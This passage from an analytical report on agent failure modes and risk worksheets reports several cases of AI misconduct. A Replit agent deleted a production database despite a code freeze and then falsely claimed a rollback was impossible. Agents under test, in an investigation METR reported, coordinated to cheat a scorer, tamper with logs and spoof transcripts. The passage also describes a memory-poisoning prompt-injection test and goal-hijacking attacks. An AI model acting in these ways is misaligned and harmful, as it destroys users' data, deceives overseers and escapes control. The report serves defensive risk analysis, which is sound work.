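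The entry is as vague about effects as the one on distributional shifts. The analyst could infer from it that a model might give wrong answers, but would be unlikely to foresee that a user might become surer of being right in a quarrel and less willing to apologize. The entry also wouldn't suggest that users' satisfaction could keep the team from noticing the problem.

The entry is more useful for choosing a control, because it directs attention to the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive a correction to the reward that subtracts a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a false claim. They have not tested it in training, and it requires a reliable way to detect such agreement. The effect of personal profiles would still largely need other controls, such as withholding the profile when the user needs a factual correction. Collecting more ratings from the same users would not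 fix the reward, because the reward model would only learn their preference for agreement more accurately.

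## Tool misuse and the move from answers to actions, from 2023

From June 2023, developers could describe their own functions to OpenAI's models, which could then output calls to them. Software carries out a tool call, often before anyone has read it, whereas a person who gets flattering advice can still ignore it. What a call did to files, accounts and databases became more important than the wording of an answer.

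### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a company connects an agent to its customer database, and an employee asks the agent to delete the test customers she added that morning. The agent's tool call goes through six steps, and each can fail.

1. Description: The software gives the model a list of tools, with a name, a short explanation and the arguments each one takes. If the list omits a tool or describes an old version of it, the model works from wrong information.
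2. Choice: The model picks a tool. It may pick one that deletes customers when the company wanted to archive them, or output the name of a tool that does not exist.
3. Arguments: The model fills in the values, here a table and a date. A date in the wrong format usually causes an error. If the model leaves the date out, the call may be valid and delete every customer.
4. Permission check: Software compares the call with what the agent is allowed to do. It may refuse a legitimate call because a password has expired, or accept a harmful one because nobody set a limit.
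5. Execution: The tool runs, but not always once. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, describe a framework that ran tools repeatedly because it handled streamed responses differently from the model's provider. A second deletion of the same rows does little harm, but a second payment would.
6. Result: The tool's output goes back into the text the model reads. In another of their cases, a data platform hid the errors from a deletion, so an agent could have continued as if the deletion had worked.

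A format check catches the badly written date but not the missing one. For an analyst, the valid calls are therefore the harder problem.

### Four causes of an empty table

If the employee finds the whole customer table empty, there are at least four possible explanations:

- The model chose the wrong tool or argument, for instance by leaving out the date.
- The call was correct but exceeded the agent's authority. The employee had asked whether to empty the table, and the agent emptied it.
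- An attacker induced the call with an instruction hidden in a customer's record.
- The connecting software was faulty. The model supplied the date, but the software dropped it on the way to the database.

All four cases have the same effect in an FMEA worksheet, but they need different controls. A preview that shows how many customers the call will delete helps catch a missing date. An agent that exceeds its authority needs a limit the model cannot change, which also reduces the damage an attacker can do. Ordinary software tests should find the connector that drops the date. The connector fault isn't strictly tool misuse, because the agent made the right call, but nobody can tell this from the empty table alone.

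Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, a 2026 update of the company's list of AI risks, similarly distinguishes agents that go off course on their own from agents redirected by outside text. It too separates them because they need different controls.

### The SaaStr database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose customers write and run software in a browser. He described the software in plain language and left the code to the agent, a practice called "vibe coding". According to SaaStr, after nine days the agent deleted the production database, which held the application's live data. The database contained 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a freeze, meant to prevent any changes to production systems (Fortune, 2025), and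 SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters.

In a 20 July post that NDTV reproduces, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and wrote that this "should never be possible". The application was a demo, but the data were real, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Lemkin put his loss at around 100 hours of work.

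The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. Replit used one database for previews, testing and production, and SaaStr says Replit's architecture had no way to enforce a freeze. Lemkin's warnings may have made a deletion less likely, but the agent could still delete data.

Cisco classifies the incident as "Excessive Agency", since the agent exceeded its authority without an attacker or an exploit. The label fits the agent's violation of the freeze well, but it could lead an analyst to look only at the agent and overlook the shared database. Developers often delete data while testing, which does no harm if the test database is separate. If it had been separate here, the same command might have done Lemkin very little harm.

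It is unclear why the model produced the command. Lemkin posted the agent's explanation, which was that it had panicked on seeing empty query results. This is weak evidence, because a model generates explanations of its behaviour the same way as any other text. The agent also wrote that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. That claim was much easier to check, and it was wrong. Lemkin reported in a post of 18 July, printed by LatestLY, that the rollback had worked.

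Replit had already stated in its public documentation that a rollback includes database changes, as The Stack pointed out, but SaaStr says the agent could not consult the company's internal documentation on the subject. The false reply should have its own row in a worksheet, as a hallucination. It would lead a user to give up on data that are still recoverable.

Within days, Replit began to separate the development and production databases, gave the agent access to the documentation, and announced a mode that lets users plan with the agent without changing anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but noted that they still would not enforce a code freeze. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads production data through a read-only copy, where it cannot delete anything, whatever the model outputs.

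Replit's *Data recovery* also describes how customers can restore the production database to an earlier point in time. Such backups help only if the agent cannot reach them. In a 2026 post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a founder using the name lifeof_jer claimed that a coding agent had deleted a company's database and its backups with one call, though this is only one side's account.

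### Faults in 40 agent projects

The Replit case shows how bad a tool call can be, but not which faults are common. Shah and colleagues studied bug reports and code changes from 40 popular Python projects on GitHub, most of them frameworks, libraries or tools for building agents. After filtering, partly with GPT-4.1, they had 13,602 items. They drew a random sample of 385, in proportion to the number from each kind of project, and two of the researchers read every item in the sample. They based their categories on these items rather than an existing list, and identified 34 fault types in 14 categories.

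| Part of the system | Faults | Largest category |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and reliability | 155 | Dependencies and environment (72) |
| Reasoning and control | 86 | Interaction with the language model (48) |
| Context and memory | 67 | Interpretation of inputs (59) |
| Tools and outside services | 62 | Shared resources such as files and databases (21) |

Only 11 faults fell under tool invocation, the category for defective tools and incorrect calls. In one, the programming agent SWE-agent supplied arguments with the wrong structure, and the calls failed.

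The most common root cause, at 28.0%, was a data schema mismatch, in which one component passes data in a form that the next cannot accept. In the Haystack framework, for example, a function returned nothing where the next step expected a group of values, and the program crashed. Dependency drift came second, at 21.9%. Agent projects rely on libraries that other people maintain, and a change in one of them can stop a project from installing or running.

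Next came:

- state management complexity (14.1%), where parts of the program disagree about what the agent has done or knows;
- model interface instability (11.6%), as when an update to OpenAI's client library dropped a timeout setting and an agent framework's requests began to fail;
- error propagation failures (8.0%), where an error gets lost or arrives without the information needed to trace it.

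These percentages are shares of 361 labelled causes, and the 14 categories add up to 370 faults, not 385. The 24 missing causes could change which cause ranks first, because schema mismatches lead dependency drift by only 22.

The team also measured which labels tend to occur together. For a rule "X goes with Y", the confidence is

confidence(X → Y) = (faults with both X and Y) / (faults with X)

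Of the 28 installation errors, 26 were associated with dependency drift, a confidence of 92.9%. In 24 cases an agent misbehaved, for example by repeating steps or losing track of a conversation, and in 12 of them the root cause was state management. What looks like poor reasoning by the model may therefore be a fault in how the program keeps its records. But 24 cases is a small sample, and Shah and colleagues say that their rules do not establish causes.

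### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Before that, developers typically wrote a custom connector for each combination of application and service, so five applications and 20 services could need 100 connectors. With MCP, each application and each service needs to implement the protocol only once, for a total of 25 implementations.

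The host is the application in which the model works, such as a chat program or a code editor. A server is a separate program that offers tools, for example one that searches a database. The host runs a client for each server to exchange messages with it. The client and server first agree on a version of the protocol, and the client requests a list of the available tools. When the model requests a tool, the client passes the request to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result. The protocol defines the form of these messages but does not check whether the user wanted the requested action, such as deleting customers.

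In *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) studied 279 projects that provide MCP servers. Of 3,282 bug reports, 407 concerned MCP. The team reviewed these by hand, set aside 24 it could not confirm or explain, and assigned 419 labels to the rest, since one report can describe several faults. About a third of the labels belong to one of the six steps of a tool call.

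| Step | Labels | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 19 | The host cannot see a tool, or sees it twice |
| Choice | 17 | All faults involving the model, such as invented commands and outdated function names |
| Arguments | 21 | A required value is missing or has the wrong type |
| Permission check | 19 | Credentials are missing, or a tool acts outside its permitted scope |
| Execution | 42 | The tool stalls, or logs a success without having changed anything |
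| Result | 18 | The response is malformed or too long for the model |

Most of the other 283 labels concern steps that must work before anyone can make a call, such as installing the server and connecting it to the host. A programmer can easily cause one such fault when a server on the user's own computer sends its messages by printing them to standard output. If the programmer also prints a routine log entry there, the host tries to read it as a message, and the connection may fail.

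Only 17 labels involve the model, partly because Taraghi and colleagues set out to study faults in server code. They also surveyed 41 people who work with MCP. Two thirds of those who answered had encountered faults in handling a tool's response, the highest share for any type. Only 20.6% had encountered authorization faults, but 25% of the severity ratings for authorization were "critical", compared with 17.4% for response handling. A count of bug reports measures how often faults occur and would miss such a difference in severity, though with so few respondents this one could be chance.

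### Ordinary faults at a new interface

Both studies suggest that many agent faults are ordinary software faults in a new place. Programmers have dealt with missing libraries, wrong file paths and badly formed web addresses for decades. Taraghi and colleagues put only 5.25% of their labels under general programming, but they sorted faults by where they arise and who can fix them. A missing library therefore counts as a server fault if it stops the server from starting, and as a tool fault if it stops a single tool. Shah and colleagues write that agent failures "differ fundamentally" from those of traditional software, but this claim is stronger than their counts support, since the largest group by far is infrastructure.

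Data schema mismatches also closely resemble a fault in the older lists. The most frequent online fault in the taxonomy by Humbatova and colleagues is an array of the wrong shape, which is also data that the next component rejects. But the wrong array usually fails every time the programmer runs the code. A language model might produce a valid call in 99 tests and a malformed one in the hundredth, so a test before release can easily miss the fault. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend checking the model's output before each tool call while the agent is running. This should stop many malformed calls, but protecting Lemkin's database would have required a different control, because a deletion command can be well formed.

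The finding is limited by what gets into a bug tracker. Both teams used closed reports from public projects and removed those that nobody could reproduce. If an agent deleted the wrong data once and behaved normally on the next attempt, the failure could easily drop out of the sample. Shah and colleagues also removed mistakes by users, and took 234 of their 385 faults from frameworks and only 37 from finished applications. One developer they surveyed wanted a category for outputs that look right but are logically wrong. The studies are also not fully independent, since Morovati and Khomh worked on both.

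The studies are therefore good evidence of the faults that developers of agent software report and fix, but poor evidence of how often agents exceed their authority. A team that filled in a worksheet from these counts alone would have many useful rows about installation and data formats, and probably too few about cases where an agent issued a valid command that nobody wanted.

### Side effects and software dependencies

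In the coverage test, an analyst in early 2020 uses the 2019 list by Siva Kumar and colleagues to examine a coding agent that can run commands on a company's database. The list's entry on side effects is about reinforcement learning, but an analyst who reads its example of a robot and a vase will probably ask what the agent could break while fixing a bug, and the database is an obvious answer.

The example also helps the analyst predict the effects. A broken vase suggests permanent damage to something unrelated to the task, and the analyst could infer the loss of customer data from that. The false reply about the rollback would be much harder to foresee.

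The entry is misleading about controls. The robot knocks over the vase because its reward covers only moving the box, so the natural remedy is to state the goal more completely and penalize damage. But Lemkin told the agent what he wanted eleven times, and it still deleted the data. A penalty during training might work better than a written warning, but a company that buys its model from a supplier usually can't retrain it. A practical analyst might think of taking the vase out of the room first, which is roughly what Replit did with the production database, but the entry doesn't suggest this.

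The entry "Exploit software dependencies" sounds like it covers dependency drift, but it requires an attacker. The analyst would write a row about corrupt outside input that causes a wrong label. That row would not cover a non-malicious library change that stops the agent from installing.

The usual control for a vulnerable library is to install the latest version quickly. This can make dependency drift worse, because the new version may be what breaks the agent. In the MCP study, eight of the 49 faults in server dependencies came from changes incompatible with earlier versions. Shah and colleagues recommend pinning each library to an exact version, which prevents such surprises but keeps old security holes open. A team has to pin versions and test each security update before adopting it, but the 2019 entry gives a reason only for the updates.

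## Errors across many steps and many agents

An agent that almost never makes a wrong tool call can still fail most of its long tasks. Suppose a task takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, and a single error ruins the result. The whole run then succeeds with probability

P = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed in about 90% of ten-step runs and about 37% of 100-step runs. To succeed in 90% of 100-step runs, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time. These figures assume that any error ruins the run and that errors are independent. Real runs rarely fit these assumptions, because agents repair some of their errors and one error often changes the chance of the next.

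### Recovery and clustering

If the agent repairs each error with probability r before it does any damage, the formula becomes

P = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

An agent that repairs half of its errors completes 61% of 100-step runs, compared with 37% if it repairs none, and one that repairs nine in ten completes 90%.

In *AGENTRX*, a Microsoft study, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) marked every failure in unsuccessful runs. They found 295 failures in 44 runs of Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs other agents that browse the web, handle files and run code. The first failure did not always decide the outcome. In one run the orchestrator recovered from a failure by switching from the web agent to the file agent, but later made up a file path and did not recover. Who&When, an earlier collection of failed runs, had marked the failure that the orchestrator recovered from. In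 *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) also criticise Who&When for marking failures that agents recover from, and expect this problem to matter more as models get better at repairing their own mistakes. Neither team measured how often agents recover from a failure and go on to complete the task.

Errors also cluster. Suppose an agent misunderstands one task in ten and gets 10% of the steps wrong on that task, but makes no errors on the other nine. It still gets 99% of steps right on average, yet it completes about 90% of its 100-step tasks. Clustering becomes a problem when one agent checks another. Two independent reviewers who each miss 10% of errors will both miss only 1%, but two copies of the same model may well miss the same 10%.

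An early mistake can also cause later ones. In another Magentic-One run, the orchestrator wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and based its plan on that assumption. At step 51 a content filter blocked a request, and the run ended with an answer that had no basis. The automatic diagnosis tool that Barke and colleagues built attributed the failure to the filter. On Magentic-One, where the median run has 33 steps, the tool identified the exact step at which recovery became impossible in 36.4% of runs at best. On Flash, a system for handling cloud outages whose median run has three steps, it did so in 82.5%. The decisive mistake is harder to find in a long run, although the two systems also differ in other ways.

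### One row at a time

In an FMEA worksheet, the assumed download and the blocked request would each get a row, with nothing connecting them. Analysts who treat each failure as the only one in the system would rate the assumed download by its immediate effect, a missing file, which looks minor. Analyzing combinations of failures soon becomes impractical. A worksheet with 200 rows has 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three, without counting the different orders in which the failures could occur.

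Some failures don't contain a faulty step. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes one in a personal assistant that Wu runs for himself. The agent noted that it had finished a task in HEARTBEAT.md, a file name that the surrounding software reserved for a special purpose. Whenever that file had any content, the software instructed the model to reply with a fixed acknowledgement if nothing needed attention, and another component removed that acknowledgement from outgoing messages. The user received no replies for 13 hours. Each component worked as designed, so an analyst checking them one by one would have found no fault to record, except perhaps that an agent could write to a reserved file.

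*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) draws the general conclusion that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system. A team can still use the worksheet by adding rows for whole-system functions such as "the user gets an answer", but it then needs a list of the ways whole runs fail.

### Lists built from records of runs

Several teams have built such lists from traces, the records of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied systems where several agents share a task. Six experts, spending more than 20 hours each, read 150 traces and noted the failures they saw, without using an existing list. The team condensed these notes into 14 failure modes, then used a language model to look for them in 1,642 traces.

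Barke and colleagues also derived their categories from the traces, but labelled each run only with the first failure the agents did not recover from. For *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) instead collected descriptions of failures from research papers and GitHub. Wu used his own incident reports.

| Study | Material | Who assigned the labels | Agreement (κ) | Categories |
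|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent systems | A language model, using the experts' definitions | 0.88 between experts; 0.77 between model and experts | 14 |
| Barke and colleagues | 170 failed runs in 11 settings | Three people | 0.89 | 9 |
| Wu | 22 incidents in one assistant | Wu and the model Claude | Not measured | 5 |
| Li and colleagues | 397 records from papers, 1,196 from GitHub | One main annotator, with a language model as reviewer | 0.61 to 0.79 between two people | 65 |

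The agreement score is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of labels on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The model that Cemri and colleagues used matched the experts on 94% of labels, but its kappa of 0.77 implies that they would have agreed on about 74% by chance. Chance agreement is this high because most failure modes are absent from most runs, so "absent" is usually the right label. The model missed 23% of the failures that the experts marked.

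The human scores are not directly comparable either. The 0.88 comes from experts who labelled 15 traces in batches of five, discussing their disagreements and revising the definitions between batches. The second annotator in the study by Li and colleagues worked without seeing the earlier labels and had 65 types to choose from, so a lower score there doesn't necessarily mean worse labelling.

### What the lists found

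In the runs that Cemri and colleagues studied, problems of system design account for 44.2% of the labels, problems between agents for 32.3% and problems with checking the result for 23.5%. The most common single modes are:

- repeating steps (15.7%);
- taking an action that doesn't match the agent's own reasoning (13.2%);
- failing to recognise that the task is finished (12.4%);
- disobeying the task specification (11.8%).

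The two modes that most clearly require a second agent, withholding information from it and ignoring its input, together make up under 3% of the failures. So most of these failures could also occur in a single agent. The traces come from older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the shares may well have changed since.

In the 170 runs that Barke and colleagues labelled, the decisive failure was most often a misread tool result (about 31%), followed by a failure to follow instructions or the agreed plan (about 24%). An invalid tool call was decisive in only one run. Much of this difference probably arises because a malformed call usually produces an error message, which gives the agent a chance to try again, whereas a misread result produces no warning.

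Li and colleagues collected failure records from GitHub and from papers. Failures of outside tools and interfaces make up 26.3% of the GitHub records but only 2.8% of those from papers. Planning failures make up 0.7% of the GitHub records and 8.1% of those from papers. Li and colleagues don't treat either set as a measure of how often failures happen, since developers may simply report what visibly breaks.

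Li and colleagues' method also separates multi-step errors into single faults. Before anyone assigned labels, a language model split each GitHub discussion into pieces with one fault each, and 301 of the 467 relevant discussions produced more than one failure. The list therefore shows where single faults occur but gives little information about how one leads to another. They did not estimate how many failures span several stages.

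They tested whether the list holds up over time. Of 69 failures from papers published after their original search, 68 fitted an existing type, and the exception was "context collapse". This is encouraging, although a list of 65 types can cover many failures, and some of the types are general labels for cases with too little detail. By their mapping, about two thirds of their records belong to types with no counterpart among the 14 modes of Cemri and colleagues. That figure is rough, because the mapping was right for only 36 of the 50 records they checked individually.

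The way a system is built also affects which failure modes apply. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that work for different parties and keep their information private. Some of its modes have no counterpart in the earlier list, such as agents never discovering that another agent has a useful ability. It leaves out repeated steps, the most common mode for Cemri and colleagues, because that mode requires a shared process.

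### Mistakes passed from one agent to the next

Many multi-agent systems include an agent that reviews the others' work. Cemri and colleagues found that systems with such a reviewer generally had fewer failures, but that the reviews were often superficial, even when the reviewer had been told to check thoroughly. In ChatDev, whose agents play roles in a software company, the agents wrote a chess program that passed review because it compiled, although no agent had checked it against the rules of chess. When the researchers added a check of the task's overall objective, ChatDev's success rate on a set of programming tasks rose by 15.6%.

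*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compares failed and successful runs on a different task. With Gemini-3-Flash, an agent approved a faulty result in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the shares were 94% and 50%. These figures don't prove that bad checking caused the failures, because a run that ends with a wrong answer will often contain a wrong approval almost by definition. The 50% in GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs suggests that many wrong approvals did no lasting harm.

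*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents worked in sequence to produce a probability. The later agents arrived at a confident figure without checking that the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. In a second case, agents criticised one another's views, and pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. These are single cases, but the second is a reason not to assume that adding reviewers will prevent the error in the first.

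### Contaminated conversations

The software around the agents can also introduce a mistake that remains in what the model reads. Wu's assistant had a monitoring program that sent alerts to the user, and the software saved one alert in the chat history as though the assistant had written it. When the user asked an unrelated question thirty-six minutes later, the model treated the alert as a task to follow up, and its reply included an instruction to give a system program full access to the disk.

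Saving the alert was harmless by itself, and the user's question was ordinary. The failure resembles an indirect prompt injection, but it had no attacker and the alert was genuine.

In another of Wu's incidents, a malformed character in scraped text caused a request to fail, and the error message ended up in the store where a nightly job kept its findings. The model that summarised the findings turned the error messages into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site where developers share models and data), and the assistant sent it to the user as a routine digest. Wu kept error messages out of the findings by sending diagnostic messages to a separate channel. Training the model to hallucinate less might have helped too, but the error messages would still have been stored as findings.

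Wu separates the trigger of an incident from the flaw that spreads it and the gap that conceals it. An analyst would probably enter a trigger, such as the malformed character, in the worksheet's cause column. Wu argues that fixing only the trigger is cosmetic, because new triggers will always turn up, but a team controls the design that spreads their effects.

### False reports of success

Failures like these last longer when the system reports success. In Wu's weekly review job, a model call failed and a backup script sent leftover headings as if they were the review. The status file recorded that the model had done the work, and the output looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks. The false report came from ordinary code, not from a model making something up.

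*MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, reports that faulty runs often finish without a hard error signal. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 agent runs on security-related tasks, and traced how a security omission at one stage carried over into the next.

Wu's assistant had 4,286 unit tests and 827 further checks, yet people reading its output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. The failures had lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks in place before each one could not have fully caught any of them, but would have given a partial warning of two. The checks he added afterwards would largely block 13 of the 15 from recurring.

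Wu included only incidents that the automatic checks had missed, which makes the zero less striking. His explanation for the misses is more informative: in 12 of the 15 cases, no check had ever covered that kind of failure. This fits the evidence from fault trees that people overlook what is missing from their list. However, Wu and Claude classified the incidents themselves, and Claude also drafted the paper.

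### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while being tested. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

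About 1,200 agents worked in separate sandboxes, closed-off environments for running software. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, writes that within four hours they had a cheat that worked throughout the test, ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept cheated solutions, and tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of the report, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 agents took part in the attack. Their apparent motive was to learn how the scoring program worked.

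A worksheet for one agent could have had rows for cheating on the test and for leaving the sandbox, but the ratings would have been misleading. Suppose each agent, working alone, has a 0.1% chance of finding a cheat. An analyst who tests one agent would give this a very low occurrence rating. With 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

If a hypothetical 0.1% of 1,200 agents find a cheat, only one or two will have it when the agents are isolated, but all 1,200 can use it when they share a message board. Results from isolated agents are therefore a poor guide to how a group that communicates will behave. The separate sandboxes were supposed to keep the agents apart, so once the agents had found a way around them, an assumption behind every row was wrong.

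According to noze, 7% of the transcripts that the incident's investigators examined were spoofed. A failure taxonomy built from such transcripts could misclassify a run because an agent had falsified the evidence.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI could redact their report. They state that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. This single incident shows that a group of agents can behave like this despite separate sandboxes, but not how often groups do.

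### Poisoning, reward hacking and Manheim's list

In the coverage test, the analyst of early 2020 first uses the 2019 list by Siva Kumar and colleagues to examine an assistant like Wu's and a large group of agents under test.

"Incomplete testing" is the most useful entry for compounding errors. A team that follows it and tests the agent on whole tasks under realistic conditions will find that the agent completes only 37% of them, even if the team had previously tested only single steps. The entry's example is a blown-down stop sign, which doesn't show that task length matters, so the analyst would have to think of length independently. Once the team sees a run fail, the effects are easy to work out. The control is sound but limited, because even thousands of tests can share the programmer's wrong assumptions, as Wu's experience shows.

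"Poisoning" is the closest match to the contaminated conversation, because earlier messages to the chatbot Tay had tainted its later messages. An analyst could use it to add a row for hostile messages in the saved history, and could infer that the assistant might give bad advice. But the obvious control, filtering what outsiders send, would have missed Wu's alert, which came from the assistant's own monitoring program. Wu now labels alerts and removes them before the model reads the conversation.

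Starting from "reward hacking", the analyst would note that agents might trick the scoring program. The analyst would expect an inflated score, not a break-in at another company, and would propose a better scoring program as the control. A better program might have removed some of the incentive to cheat, but it would not have stopped the agents from communicating.

Manheim's list, unlike the 2019 one, is about several agents. "Accidental steering", in which individually harmless actions add up to damage, gives an analyst a good reason to test the agents together. However, his models assume that agents don't explicitly coordinate, and his definition requires an agent to harm its own outcome. In July the agents coordinated, apparently to improve their results. Manheim acknowledges that his list would exclude agents coordinating to manipulate a system. An analyst who read that caveat would be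 better prepared for the July incident than one who read only the five entries.

The list gives little guidance on controls for such a case. Manheim considers human oversight but thinks it is already infeasible in many systems, and few teams could read 70,000 messages in a week.

"Input spoofing and filtering" is the nearest entry for mistakes that one agent passes to the next, although it was written for cases with an opponent. An analyst could adapt it to agents that feed each other wrong results. But the suggested check is whether the sender is trustworthy, and an honest agent that has misread a tool result would pass.

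## How the catalogues were revised between 2020 and 2026

Siva Kumar and colleagues called their 2019 list a living document that would evolve with the threats. A copy of Microsoft's web page from 28 May 2026 still shows the date November 2019 and the same 17 entries. Microsoft kept studying AI failures but listed the new ones elsewhere. Microsoft says it worked with MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, and 11 other organisations in 2020 on a matrix of attacks on machine learning. It published a taxonomy of the ways agents fail in April 2025 and a second version in June 2026.

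BIML also wrote a new list instead of revising its old one. Its 2020 analysis had 78 risks, and its separate 2024 list for language models had 81. The two lists cover different systems, and any number of entries could have changed between them, so the totals don't show how many new risks language models brought.

Leaving an old list unchanged lets an engineer and a lawyer refer to the same entry years apart, which is useful because Microsoft built its threat model and its bug bar around the 17 entries. But the page refers only to those two older documents, so an engineer who finds it while designing an agent would not learn from it that Microsoft has a newer list for agents.

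### Twenty-seven ways an agent can fail

*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (2025), by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, bases its list on a failure mode and effects analysis of agents already in use and agents the team expected. The team, which again included Siva Kumar, interviewed outside developers, attacked working systems to make them fail, reviewed code and threat models, and consulted research, security and product groups across Microsoft.

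A security failure compromises the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, while a safety failure typically harms users or society. The team calls a failure mode novel if it occurs only in agents, and existing if it also occurs in other AI systems but is more likely or more harmful in agents.

| | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Novel** | Agent compromise; agent injection (an attacker adds a new agent); agent impersonation; agent provisioning poisoning (an attacker tampers with the way new agents are created); agent flow manipulation; multi-agent jailbreaks | Harmful content in messages between agents; unequal service to different users; loss of an organisation's knowledge; putting the task ahead of people's safety |
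| **Existing** | Memory poisoning; knowledge base poisoning; cross-domain prompt injection; bypass of human approval; tool compromise; incorrect permissions; resource exhaustion; insufficient isolation; excessive agency; loss of data provenance | Insufficient transparency; parasocial relationships; bias amplification; impersonation of users; requests for consent that users cannot understand; hallucinations; misinterpretation of instructions |

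The 2025 list classes 17 failure modes as existing, and the 2019 list also had 17 modes, but this is a coincidence. The two sets overlap most clearly on poisoning. The 2025 list counts hallucination and prompt injection as existing failures, although the 2019 list included neither.

The taxonomy is more useful than its predecessor to someone filling in a worksheet. Every entry has a sample scenario, and the ten novel entries also list likely effects from a set of eight. These effects aren't very specific, though. All six novel security modes have the same six: misalignment, abuse of the agent's actions, harm to users, loss of trust, bad decisions and denial of service. An analyst who copied them into the worksheet could not use them to tell an impersonated agent from a jailbroken one.

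Bryan and colleagues also recommend controls, which Siva Kumar and colleagues had declined to do. They group the controls into seven areas of design, such as giving each agent its own identity and restricting which components can write to memory, but the analyst still has to match controls to failure modes. They do not rate the failure modes for severity, occurrence or detection, although they call prompt injection from outside sources potentially the most significant one for agents.

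Some of the scenarios closely resemble later incidents. In one, a user discussing a single database record asks the agent to "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table. In another, an agent adding entries to a nearly full database deletes all the old ones to make room. Three months later, Replit's agent deleted SaaStr's database. Neither scenario includes the explicit freeze that Lemkin had declared, but an analyst who read them would have had good reason to add a row for deleted production data and enter the right effect.

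The entry for agent flow manipulation nearly covers Wu's incident, but its definition requires an attacker, and the incident had none. In the team's scenario, an attacker gets an agent to end its output with the word STOP, which the surrounding software treats as a command to end the process. Wu's assistant stopped delivering replies for a similar reason, after it wrote to a reserved file.

### One email in the assistant's memory

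Bryan and colleagues tested one of their entries, memory poisoning, on an email assistant they had built with GPT-4o. The assistant could save facts to memory and look them up later. The first email included an instruction to forward all future correspondence about the company's code to an outside address. The team then sent 30 harmless emails, ten of which concerned the code and called for a reply.

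The attack worked in four of the ten cases. In the other six, the assistant had not checked its memory before replying. When the team changed the instructions to encourage this check, the success rate rose to over 80%. Ten emails are too few for a precise estimate, but the records of the failed attempts support the explanation. A developer could easily make the same change to get better replies, without realising it would also make an old poisoned email more dangerous.

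The assistant handled unrelated emails correctly throughout, so a test of its general performance would not have revealed the attack. The row would therefore need a poor detection rating. Bryan and colleagues suggest requiring outside approval before the assistant saves anything to memory, and checking each memory for relevance before it affects an action.

### Chatbots between the two lists

Bryan and colleagues kept the 2025 taxonomy focused by leaving out failures that agents inherit from the underlying language model, unless the agent setting adds something new. As a result, neither of Microsoft's two lists is written for a chatbot that only answers questions. The 2019 list mostly describes classifiers and game-playing systems, and the 2025 list describes agents.

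Sycophancy falls into this gap. It could arguably have qualified for the 2025 taxonomy, because many agents remember their users, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that adding a user profile made all 14 models they tested agree inappropriately more often. The taxonomy already describes something close to this under "bias amplification", in a scenario where a user repeatedly expresses misogynistic views and the agent stores them and over time begins to promote them back to the user. An analyst who read this entry would probably write a row about prejudice, and would be less likely to think of an assistant that praises a bad business plan or takes the user's side in a quarrel.

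### Seven additions in June 2026

Microsoft gives four reasons for revising the agent taxonomy after a year:

- OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents, came out in January 2026 and spread faster than security teams could prepare for. An early audit found 512 vulnerabilities, and its marketplace for add-ons contained 336 malicious ones.
- MCP became the usual way to connect models to tools. In 2025, the public register of software flaws gained 99 entries for MCP-related software.
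- Companies began to use agents that operate a computer through its screen, which the first version had not covered separately.
- Microsoft's red team, the staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, had spent 12 months testing agents in use.

The second version adds seven entries. Some are new, while others separate or update something in the first version.

| Addition | What happens | Relation to earlier entries |
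|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | An outside plugin, prompt template or tool description contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour | Microsoft calls it novel, because the attack was not possible until agents began to use tool descriptions from outside registries |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent to another goal | Separated from agent compromise |
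| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and the orchestrator does not check | Overlaps with agent impersonation |
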